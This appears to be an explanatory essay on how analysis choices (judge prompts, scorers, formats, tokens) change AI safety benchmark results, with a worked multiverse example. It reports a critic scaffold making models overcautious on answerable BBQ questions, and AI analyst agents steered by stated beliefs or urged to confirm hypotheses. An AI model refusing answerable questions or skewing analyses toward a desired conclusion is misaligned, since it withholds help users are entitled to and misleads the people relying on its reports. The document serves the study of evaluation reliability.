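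Even a choice within BBQ can reverse the result. Half of its questions are ambiguous, meaning the passage doesn't contain the answer and the model should say so. The other half can be answered from the passage. With the critic, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the ambiguous questions but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the others, apparently because the critic made models reluctant to name anyone even when the passage gave the answer. One of the 29 listed choices is whether to use only the ambiguous questions, which would turn the overall effect into a gain of about 2.2 points.

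This is a Type N decision in Del Giudice and Gangestad's terms. Scoring only the ambiguous questions measures whether a model avoids stereotypes when it lacks information, but a model that always answered "unknown" would get a perfect score. Including the other questions penalizes this overcaution.

Gringras does not name the nine exploratory choices in the paper, so the exact cause of the reversal is uncertain. Model selection may contribute, since the critic lowered the scores of GPT-5.2 and Mistral by 3.9 points each and raised Llama's by 3.8. The 384 specifications can't cover every combination of the nine choices, because even two options per choice would give 512. The 74.2% figure therefore depends on which combinations Gringras left out. Like any share of significant results, it also isn't the probability that the effect is real.

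The large sample is a further reason. With about 15,000 answers per setup, the confidence interval extends only about 0.7 points to either side, so moving the average from −0.8 to +0.8 changes the result from significantly worse to significantly better. To account for this, Gringras decided in advance to treat effects within 2 points of zero as practically equivalent to no effect. The multi-agent effect meets that standard overall, but a developer who concluded that the critic was harmless would miss the 17-point loss on questions with a clear answer.

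The standard error formula also affects which comparisons are significant. The first version of the primary curve used a formula that treated all answers as independent, although every setup used the same questions. Such a comparison cancels out differences in question difficulty, so the formula overstated the error. When Gringras corrected it, 13 of the 54 comparisons (18 specifications for each of three scaffolds) became significant. All 13 involved ReAct or the multi-agent setup. Map-reduce was significant under both formulas.

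### Multiple choice or open-ended

Because map-reduce was hiding the answer options, Gringras ran a separate experiment to test the effect of removing them. Five models answered 220 questions twice, once with the options and once without them, in free-form text.

| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
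| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

When models answered in their own words instead of choosing from listed options, they scored 5 to 20 points higher on the three safety benchmarks but 9 points lower on MMLU. The MMLU drop makes sense if recognizing a correct answer is easier than producing one, though some of it comes from questions that depend on their answer options. Removing three questions that referred to the missing options cut the gap from 8.8 points to 6.0 among direct answers.

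The sycophancy result also has a plausible explanation. A multiple-choice question lists the agreeable answer as an option, while a model answering freely has to come up with it. But the experiment can't establish this because the scoring changed along with the format. A program matched each multiple-choice letter against an answer key, while Gemini 3 Flash scored the open-ended answers with a different rubric for each benchmark. If Gemini is more lenient than the key, the open-ended score will be higher even if the model behaves identically in both formats. Hua and colleagues found a similar problem when rigid scoring made models look far more sensitive to prompt format than they were.

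Gringras had GPT-5.2 rescore 200 answers from the main study. It agreed with the original scores on 90% of the answers it could score, but the two overall safety rates differed by 4.5 points, about as much as the format gaps on BBQ and TruthfulQA. We can't subtract this difference from those gaps, because the 200 answers came from a different set. The near-zero gap on facts about AI offers little reassurance, because it is based on ten questions and its confidence interval runs from −16 to +15. A better design would use the same judge for both kinds of answer and have people check a sample without knowing which format each answer came from.

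The study's revision is further evidence that these gaps are fragile. The first version, published in March 2026, reported a gap of 16 points on BBQ, and the revision reported 5. The open-ended score was about 99% in both versions, but the multiple-choice score rose from about 83% to about 94%.

Matching letters can also cause large scoring errors. In a side test, Gringras found a 48-point difference between two agent toolkits on the questions about AI. One toolkit produced single letters, while the other produced sentences such as "I can determine that...", and the letter-matching program counted the word "I" as answer option I. Correcting this reduced the difference to 15 points.

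### Twelve prompts for one judge

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how much the wording of a judge's instructions matters. Six models responded once to each of 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then classified every response as harmful or not under 12 different prompts. All 12 defined harm as specific information that would help someone carry out the request.

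The prompts differed in two planned ways. Half asked the judge to assess each claim in the response separately, and half asked for one overall verdict. Half gave the judge an expert persona, such as "a senior AI safety evaluator", and half did not. For each of the four combinations, Zhang wrote three versions that were meant to differ only in surface wording.

| Model judged | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Largest gap from surface wording |
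|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |

The share of DeepSeek's responses judged harmful varied by 24.2 points, although the responses were the same every time. Most of this variation came from the surface wording of the judge prompt. Asking for an overall verdict raised the average rate by only about 3 points, and removing the persona raised it by 1.5.

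The third version of each prompt was the strictest for five of the six models, whichever combination it belonged to. Zhang points to its different persona, a "seasoned content safety specialist", but the third version was also strict in the prompts without a persona, so something else must be involved. With only three versions per combination, the study can show that wording matters a great deal, but not which words are responsible.

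The type of harm matters even more for interpreting the 24-point figure. Rates for copyright requests, such as reproducing song lyrics or book passages, varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, so it alone could account for about 10 of the roughly 12 points by which the average rate over the six models moved. Judges seem to disagree mainly over whether a partial or paraphrased copy counts as harmful. The range for chemical and biological requests was 4.3 points, which is large relative to the average harmful rate of 5.5%.

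These results don't establish which prompt is right. The strictest prompt might catch real harm that the others miss, or it might flag harmless responses. Zhang had no human labels to compare the verdicts with, and so describes the benchmark as under-specified rather than inaccurate. Averaging the 12 rates wouldn't solve this, because the errors may not cancel out.

Zhang also tried three judge models, but each received different prompts. GLM-5 gave the highest harmful rates, averaging 14.2% compared with 7.9% for Sonnet. But GLM-5 received all the third versions of the prompts, which were the strict ones for Sonnet too, so the prompts may explain its higher rates.

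### Wording or noise?

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same answer when nothing has changed. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separated this noise from the effect of wording for 25 judges. Each judge assessed every item four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one. They measured the effect of wording as the agreement between a judge's verdicts under the two different instructions minus the agreement between its verdicts under the same instruction.

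For example, if a judge gives the same verdict 97% of the time when the wording stays the same and 90% of the time when it changes, rewording lowers its consistency by 7 points. This subtraction can mislead when the judge is very noisy. If the two rates are 80% and 78%, the drop is only 2 points because the judge was already inconsistent before the wording changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results for judges whose consistency is below 90% when the wording stays the same.

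Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the loss was large enough to matter by the study's threshold. The largest loss, about three times the next largest, occurred when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Judgments were more stable when judges chose between two answers or two labels. None of the tasks concerned safety, but the comparison suggests that a safety test with a graded harmfulness score needs more checking than one with a yes-or-no verdict.

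### Swapping prompts and scorers

Two safety benchmarks usually differ in both their prompts and their scoring, so a difference in results could come from either. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the two by splitting each of five benchmarks into a prompt set and a scorer, which consists of a judge model, its instructions, a rubric and a scale. They ran every prompt set with every scorer, for 25 combinations, on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers scored that same answer.

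All five benchmarks base their harm categories on the usage policies of major AI companies, but their scorers have very different standards. These are the results for the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any real attempt to answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | Answers that are specific and convincing | about 45% |
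| HarmEval | Answers that raise an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Answers that clearly violate a usage policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Answers with specific harmful details | about 12% |

On their own, the first and last rows would give opposite impressions of the same answers. Each scorer is a reasonable measure of something, but "attempts to answer" and "gives harmful details" are different properties, so a multiverse analysis should not treat these scorers as interchangeable.

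Changing the scorer generally moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 points across scorers and 9.9 across prompt sets. But the pattern held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive. They swapped whole scorers, so their results don't show whether the judge model, the instructions or the rubric was responsible.

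JailbreakBench's strict scorer gave the most consistent rates across prompt sets. But because it requires specific details, it may miss responses that are harmful in a more general way.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then checked whether benchmark categories with the same name measure the same thing. If "fraud" is a real property of models, two benchmarks should rank models similarly on fraud. Those two rankings should also match more closely than one benchmark's rankings on fraud and on other harms, which could be similar just because they share a scorer. Only four of ten categories passed this test. Benchmarks agreed better on concrete harms such as fraud and adult content than on privacy, political campaigning and hate, where context matters more. A claim that one model protects privacy better than another may therefore depend on the benchmark.

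### Judges and unfamiliar answers

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on a sample of ordinary answers. The judge may do worse on answers unlike those in the sample. Zhang cites work by Schwinn and colleagues in which judges fell to near-random accuracy on answers produced under adversarial attack. Zhang also cites work by Eiras and colleagues in which small changes in writing style raised a judge's miss rate on harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points.

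The effect on a benchmark score is easy to calculate. If a share *h* of the answers is harmful, the judge misses a share *m* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, the measured rate is

measured rate = *h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*

Suppose two models both give harmful answers 20% of the time, and the judge never flags a harmless one. If the judge misses 5% of the first model's harmful answers, the measured rate is 19%. If the second model's style makes the judge miss 29%, the measured rate is 14.2%, and the second model looks safer. A near-random judge flags harmful and harmless answers about equally often, so the measured rate is close to the judge's false-positive rate whatever the model does.

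Judges can also overestimate how often attacks succeed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite work by Zhu and colleagues that found three- or fourfold overestimates, depending on the target model. False positives can easily have this effect when few attacks succeed. If 5% of attacks succeed and the judge catches them all but also flags 12% of the failures, the measured success rate is 16.4%.

A specification curve would not reveal such errors if the judges share them. One judge run with twelve different prompts might miss harm written in an unfamiliar style every time, and the agreement would look like robustness. The remedy is to have people label some answers from every model and every kind of attack in the evaluation, since a judge may be accurate on one model's answers but not on another's.

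### Which rankings hold

A uniformly strict judge raises every model's harmful rate, so rankings could be stable even when the rates are not. The rankings from Zhang's 12 prompts had an average Kendall's τ of 0.89. Under every prompt, DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate and MiniMax M2 had or tied for the lowest. The order of the models in between was less stable. When Zhang resampled the requests, the order of GLM-5 and Sonnet depended on the prompt in 84% of resamples, and the order of Kimi and Sonnet did in 68%.

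Of the two ends of the ranking, only DeepSeek's is clearly stable, although Zhang describes both as stable. A position's stability depends on the distance to the next model, not on being first or last. GPT-4.1 and MiniMax both had very low harmful rates, so they changed places between prompts in 51.5% of resamples.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell found a similar pattern when ranking their 13 models from least safe (1) to safest (13). They left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which rated nearly everything unsafe. Gemma 2 9B always ranked between 11 and 13, and two models modified to stop them refusing always ranked between 1 and 4. Models in the middle moved much more, especially those fine-tuned for a specialty such as finance or medicine. One finance model moved across nine positions.

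The order of two models quickly becomes more stable as the average difference between their harmful rates grows. Suppose this difference is roughly normally distributed across specifications, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the average difference is 3 points, the order reverses in about 16% of specifications, and the flip rate is 2 × 0.16 × 0.84, or about 27%. If the average difference is 12 points, reversals are extremely rare.

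Large gaps between models survive only if both models are scored on the same benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest direct score in Gringras's study, 89.6% compared with 85.2% for Opus. But Gemini's score leaves out sycophancy, by far the hardest benchmark, because the answers recorded for it came from the wrong model. On the three benchmarks that both completed, Opus's score works out to about 94%, higher than Gemini's 89.6%.

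Some apparent reversals may also be due to sampling error. In the experiment on answer formats, GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Opus on multiple-choice questions (57.1% to 42.1%), but less often when the models answered in their own words (60.0% to 75.0%). Gringras takes this as evidence that the format can change how models rank. But Opus also led on the roughly 500 multiple-choice questions in the main study, by 49.0% to 42.5%, so the reversal may be due more to which 70 questions were in the experiment than to the format.

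Combining benchmarks into one safety score makes rankings even less certain. Gringras estimated how reliably an average over four benchmarks would separate the models if the four were replaced with others of the same kind. The reliability coefficient was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. Four benchmarks are too few to tell whether such a score ranks models well or hardly at all.

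The same reasoning applies to release decisions, which often depend on a threshold rather than a ranking. Suppose a developer may release a model only if its harmful rate is below 20%. GPT-4.1 passes under all 12 of Zhang's prompts. DeepSeek V3 passes under 3 and fails under 9, so two different prompts drawn at random would give opposite results for it 41% of the time.

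## Designing and reporting a multiverse for a safety conclusion

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its new chat model, A, refuses harmful requests at least 5 percentage points more often than its old one, B. This hypothetical example is small enough to follow from the first decision to the published claim.

The analyst first writes down what would make the claim fail. "A refuses more often" fails once the difference reaches zero, while "at least 5 points more often" fails at 4.9. The analyst must also decide whether the estimate has to reach 5 points or the whole confidence interval has to lie above 5, and which conditions of use the claim covers. For a product, these are the settings its customers get, but for a model with public weights they include whatever settings its users might choose.

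The choice of specifications also depends on the purpose of the analysis. Short et al. explain that an analyst who wants to know why published results disagree should include every method that careful researchers use, but one who wants to know whether A really refuses more often should leave out inferior methods.

### Listing and sorting the options

Next, the analyst lists every choice made in getting from the raw requests to the refusal rates, and gives a source for each option, such as a published evaluation or the model's documentation. Short et al. describe three ways to find options: searching the literature, consulting experts, and asking many analysts for their preferred method. Requiring a source makes it harder to invent options that favor the claim, but a sourced option can still be flawed, because many sources may repeat the same mistake.

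Options that make sense separately can also clash. A 200-token limit may suit a model that answers immediately, but a reasoning model could use all 200 tokens before starting its answer. Short et al. advise checking every combination and publishing the excluded ones with the reasons for excluding them.

Two well-sourced options may still measure different things. In behavioral experiments, researchers score performance either as the share of correct responses or as d′, which corrects for a tendency to favor one response. Short et al. call both measures defensible but not equivalent. A safety analyst could similarly report the share of harmful requests a model refuses, or subtract from that the share of harmless requests it refuses. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the first measure and 0 on the second.

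The analyst therefore sorts the options into equivalent, uncertain and wrong, which correspond roughly to Del Giudice and Gangestad's Types E, U and N. Three choices from earlier sections show how this works:

| Choice | Equivalent | Uncertain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS token | With or without it, for OLMo 2's answers | With or without it, for a model nobody has tested both ways | Without it, for Gemma 7B |
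| Precision | BF16 or FP32, for an average refusal rate | An 8-bit version whose refusals nobody has compared with the original's | A 4-bit version, for a claim about a 16-bit product |
| Chat template | Neutral system prompts with the same meaning, inside the template | With or without the developer's default system prompt, if customers can remove it | No template, for a claim about a chat product |

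Whether an option is wrong depends on the claim. A chat product's server adds the chat template automatically, so runs without it test a setup that no customer sees. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave the template out, so a claim about misuse of a downloadable model also needs runs without the template, in a separate multiverse.

A wrong option can produce the most striking result in the analysis. In *Analytic variability and multiverse analysis*, Poldrack fitted 48 models of how bill length and bill depth vary together in 333 penguins. The relationship was clearly positive in most models but clearly negative in some, all of which omitted species. Longer bills are deeper within each of the three species, but differences between the species reverse the pattern when an analyst pools them. Someone who treated all 48 models as equally good would call the relationship fragile,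 although it is stable within species.

A quick test, such as measuring the model's loss with and without BOS, can often settle an uncertain option. The analyst can run any options that are still uncertain in a separate multiverse. The size of the result is never a reason to drop an option. Short et al. warn that a larger effect may come from a biased measurement, so a smaller difference between A and B doesn't justify discarding a judge.

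### Registering the plan

Before the main run, the analyst publishes a timestamped plan. It should contain the claim and its threshold, the options and their sources, the excluded combinations, the test requests, the rule for failed runs and the summary figures to report. Short et al. argue that a multiverse still needs a public plan, because an analyst who has seen the results can leave out the specifications that gave unwelcome ones. Some researchers think a multiverse makes the plan unnecessary.

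A small pilot with other requests helps find faults such as a doubled BOS token. The plan should also set the random seeds, which determine a program's random draws. Poldrack compared two classifiers on 50 artificial data sets with 1,000 seeds each. Their average accuracies were almost identical, 72.76% and 72.80%, but depending on the seed, either classifier could beat the other by almost 10 points. Averaging over several seeds in every specification keeps this noise from being mistaken for an effect of the choices.

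### Eight results and one sentence

The analyst in the example ends up with two prompt formats, two wordings of the judge's instructions and two limits on answer length, which combine to give eight specifications. The table shows A's refusal rate minus B's, in percentage points.

| | Judge 1, short limit | Judge 1, long limit | Judge 2, short limit | Judge 2, long limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
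| Format 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 |

Six of the eight differences are positive, and four reach the 5-point threshold. The flip rate is 0.57, so two different specifications drawn at random are slightly more likely to disagree about the claim than to agree. The median of 4.5 falls in the gap between 3 and 6, so it describes none of the results well.

The average difference is 7.5 points in format 1 and 0.5 in format 2, and the choice of format explains 82% of the variance. The judge's wording explains 15% and the length limit 2%. The small remainder arises because the judge's wording changes the result by 4 points in format 2 but by 2 in format 1.

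A developer who ran only the top-left specification would report a comfortable 9 points. Changing the format alone reduces this to 3 and breaks the claim, so the minimum specification perturbation is 1. Changing the judge's wording as well gives −1, which reverses the order of the models. The report should therefore carry a sentence like this:

> Model A refused harmful requests more often than model B in six of eight specifications (median difference 4.5 points, range −2 to 9). The difference reached the claimed 5 points only in the four specifications that used format 1. Changing the format alone reduced it to below 5 points, and changing the judge's wording as well reversed the order of the models.

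If A's server always uses format 1, format 2 was a wrong option and the claim holds in all four remaining specifications. If the analyst notices this only after seeing the results, the narrower claim needs to be tested on a new set of requests, since the analyst may have chosen it because it fit the results.

The report also needs confidence intervals. Suppose each difference has a margin of error of 2.5 points. Only the intervals around 9 and 8 lie entirely above 5, and those around 2, −1 and −2 lie entirely below it. The other three intervals include 5, so those specifications are inconclusive. All eight specifications use the same requests, so the analyst can't treat them as eight independent tests.

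A claim about a model's internals also needs a statement of its assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask researchers to list the assumptions that connect their evidence to a causal conclusion, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section on such assumptions. A multiverse doesn't replace this list, because all its specifications may share an assumption. Every version of an activation-patching study, for example, might assume that the patch does not activate a backup circuit.

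### Keeping failed runs in view

Suppose the software can't read judge 2's verdicts in format 2, so the two negative results are missing. An analyst who dropped these specifications without comment could report that A refused more often in all six that remained, with a median difference of 6.5 points. An honest analyst would report that four of the eight specifications met the threshold, two did not, and two failed to run, and could add that between four and six would have met it if all had run.

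*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of failure in a real text analysis. Linde and colleagues revisited a study of German politicians that had used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to label sentences expressing communion (roughly, warmth and concern for others) and found more of them from politicians in left-leaning parties. They varied the labeling method, the training data, the sample of sentences and the statistical model, producing 960 specifications. The labeling methods included four other language models, smaller fine-tuned ones and a much older type of classifier.

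Most results pointed in the same direction as the original finding. But one language model, Teuken, failed to label more than half the sentences under every setting, and a fine-tuned model failed completely in 36 cases. The missing labels were also spread unevenly across the parties, which were the subject of the study. In their specification curves, Linde and colleagues marked the specifications that failed completely and grouped the others by failure rate, so readers can see which estimates are based on incomplete data. A safety analyst should likewise report failures separately for each model, because one model's style might be harder for a judge to process.

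An analyst can retry failed runs if the same rule applies to every specification. In another study, Linde and colleagues ran each of 144 specifications ten times after some had stalled, and at least half the attempts at each one succeeded.

They also had trouble sorting the labeling methods. The original researchers chose DeepSeek-V3 because it scored best on a test set, which suggests that the other methods were inferior and should be left out of the multiverse. Linde and colleagues kept them, partly because a method with a good overall score can still make more mistakes on some parties than on others. Similarly, a judge in a safety test can be accurate overall but biased toward one model.

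### Running fewer specifications

Many choices affect only how the analyst scores an answer, so one stored answer can serve several specifications. With 1,000 requests, the analyst can run all eight specifications on both models with 4,000 answers, one per request for each model and format, instead of 16,000. The judge's wording doesn't affect the answers, and the analyst can cut the long answers to get the short ones. The judge still gives up to 16,000 verdicts. In a probe study, one run of the model can similarly supply activations from every layer and position.

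Simson, Pfisterer and Kern used stored predictions in this way to study fairness in *One Model Many Scores* (2024). They trained models on American census data to predict who has public health insurance. Varying nine design choices gave 61,440 models. Their fairness score was the larger of two gaps between racial groups, one in true-positive rate and the other in false-positive rate, so 0 is perfectly fair and 1 is as unfair as possible. They scored every model's predictions in 28 ways, varying how they grouped the races, whether they left out some groups and which part of the population they tested. This produced 1,720,320 scores without training any more models.

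For 94.5% of the models, the fairness score changed by at least 0.9 depending on the evaluation. Simson and colleagues warn that a developer could use this freedom for "fairness hacking" by choosing an evaluation that makes a discriminatory model look fair. The range shows the room for manipulation, but it probably exaggerates how much honest evaluators would disagree. Some options are hard to defend, and Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving groups out. Others test a different population, such as the residents of San Francisco. The smallest racial groups also contain so few people that chance alone can produce extreme rates.

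A fractional design saves more by running a balanced subset of the grid. In the refusal example, four specifications are enough to include every pair of options once:

| Format | Judge | Length limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Short | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | Long | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | Long | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | Short | −1 |

Format 1 averages 7.5 and format 2 averages 0.5, a gap of 7 points, as in the full grid. The judge effect of 3 points also matches. But both length limits average 4, so length seems to make no difference, although its true effect is 1 point. In this design, the analyst can't separate the effect of length from the interaction between format and judge, and here the two cancel.

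Larger designs can avoid this confusion. With seven two-option choices, 16 well-chosen specifications out of 128 can separate each choice's average effect from all interactions between pairs of choices. But they can't separate all of those interactions from one another, and interactions may be important. In Simson and colleagues' first analysis, the split between training and test data explained 37.5% of the variance in fairness, the cutoff for turning a predicted probability into a yes or no explained 8.1%, and the interaction between the two explained another 31.3%.

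Random sampling requires no assumptions about interactions. Simson and colleagues recalculated the importance of each choice and interaction from a random 1% of their models, about 614. The results correlated with those from the full set at 0.996 on average, mostly because the sample identified the few large effects correctly. The rank correlation, which gives small effects equal weight, was 0.53 with the 1% sample and 0.94 with a 20% sample.

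A random sample of specifications is good for estimating how often a claim holds, but it can miss rare failures. If a claim fails in 1% of specifications, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing every failure. Analysts can reduce this risk by first running the specifications closest to the baseline. With ten two-option choices, only 10 of the 1,024 specifications differ from the baseline in one choice and 45 in two. Running those 55 shows whether the minimum specification perturbation is 1 or 2, and analysts can then sample randomly from the rest.

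### Letting AI agents write the specifications

Researchers used to spend a long time listing analysis options and programming them. Several teams showed in 2026 that AI agents can do much of this work. The teams studied social science, medical and financial data rather than safety tests, but a safety analyst could use agents in the same way.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, divided the work among agents so that none checked its own output. One agent read a published paper's data and code and listed alternative choices. Another rated each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and chose the significance test before any results existed. A third wrote the program to run the specifications, and a fourth checked the code. Across ten papers, the agents proposed 1,857 options, rated 952 of them valid, and produced 1,755 estimates. The median cost was $56 per paper, for about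 three hours of work.

The share of specifications that supported a paper's main result, in both sign and significance, ranged from 0% to 78%. In five of the ten papers, the original data did not support an explicit claim the researchers had made about an analytical choice. Three of these claims were that a choice made no material difference to the results. The checks were necessary, because the reviewing agents found five errors serious enough to invalidate results and about 40 other major problems.

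The main weakness is that agents can overlook the same options. In a pilot study, Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude agents the same financial data and six hypotheses. Every agent estimated trends with ordinary linear regression. In an earlier study of similar questions, 58% of human teams had instead calculated relative changes, which no agent did. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the wording of the task may have contributed. Different versions of Claude also tended to make different choices. For one hypothesis, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose one measure and all of the Opus agents chose another.

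Gao and Xiao then repeated the analysis of the ten papers with another company's model. It reached the same overall verdict on six papers and gave the same rating to 66% of the options that both models had proposed. For one paper, the original agents found that 10% of specifications supported the result, while the new agents found 46% because they did not propose controlling for an existing trend. Overlooking an option made the result look more robust in every case Gao and Xiao observed. It is therefore sensible to combine lists of options from several companies' models and from people, and then sort the combined list.

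### Steering the agents

Agents can also favor the conclusion someone wants. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a short statement of belief, such as support for or opposition to immigration, and told them to analyze a data set rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. On whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, the average gap between the estimates of agents given opposing beliefs was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real link.

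Reviewing the final reports did not reveal the problem. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 analyses, and a majority of human experts approved 31 of the 40 they checked. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round, then diverged as the agents decided what to try next. The agents' choice of which model to report widened the gap further.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a weaker effect of belief. Telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed their conclusions only modestly, while encouraging them to search for supporting results had a much larger effect. The share of agents that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data set, between those told it was implausible and those urged most strongly to confirm it. Excluding the analyses that an AI auditor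 rejected, about a third of the 4,946, narrowed this gap but did not close it. Miao's agents may have been easier to steer because they had ten rounds in which to act on their beliefs.

Miao and colleagues suggest using agents to detect selective reporting as well. They collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed review, at a cost of about $100, and defined the *m-value* of a reported result as

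*m* = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result at least as high, share with a result at least as low)

A small *m*-value means that few reasonable analyses give such an extreme result. Of the human teams' results, 13.5% had an *m*-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the same collection.

A low *m*-value may indicate selective reporting, but it could also mean that people use good methods that agents rarely try. The *m*-value treats the frequency of an analysis as its probability, so it depends on which agents and instructions produced the collection. It also measures how unusual a result is, not whether a safety claim holds when the analysis options change. In the refusal example, the 9-point result has an *m*-value of 2 × 1/8, or 0.25, which is not unusual, yet the claim fails when one option is changed.

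For a safety claim, the best protection is to let agents propose options but hide the results from them until the list of options is final. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data. Someone with no stake in the outcome should also review the list, particularly if the agents run on the developer's own model.

### Should the field standardize instead?

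A critic could argue that the field should agree on one good way to measure refusals instead of running a multiverse. The arguments for a standard prompt format apply here too, and a single specification takes less computation. With a multiverse, people would just argue about the list of options instead of the result, and developers could pad that list while critics could fill it with poor specifications. Katrin Auspurg criticized a multiverse by Ganslmeier and Vlandas, which Linde and colleagues point out had 3.6 billion specifications, and warned that such exercises end up "needlessly eroding trust in science".

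These are good reasons to keep a multiverse small, but a standard doesn't remove specification error. In the example, every laboratory would find that A refuses 6 to 9 points more often if the standard were format 1, but a difference between −2 and 3 points if it were format 2. Either result would be reproducible, and nobody would know that the other format gives a different one. Developers would also have an incentive to train their models to refuse in the standard format, and this behavior might not carry over to other formats. In the circuit study, fixing the most influential choice still left a flip rate of 0.59.

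A standard is better than a multiverse when one option is clearly right, such as including the BOS token for Gemma 7B. But Short et al. caution that choosing a single best analysis needs support from theory, simulations or cross-validation, and no such support exists for choosing one neutral prompt format over another.

Using both a standard specification and a multiverse is probably best. The standard alone is enough for comparisons where the gap is much larger than the variation between specifications. When a claim could decide whether a developer releases a model, the developer should also run a modest multiverse around that standard. ARC Prize already does a small version of this by publishing scores from two harnesses.

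A regulator or benchmark organization could standardize the multiverse by publishing one list of preprocessing options for every developer to run. Developers could then no longer pad the list or choose a convenient one, and their results would be comparable. Developers could still train their models on the published formats, so the organization should keep some equivalent formats secret until the test.
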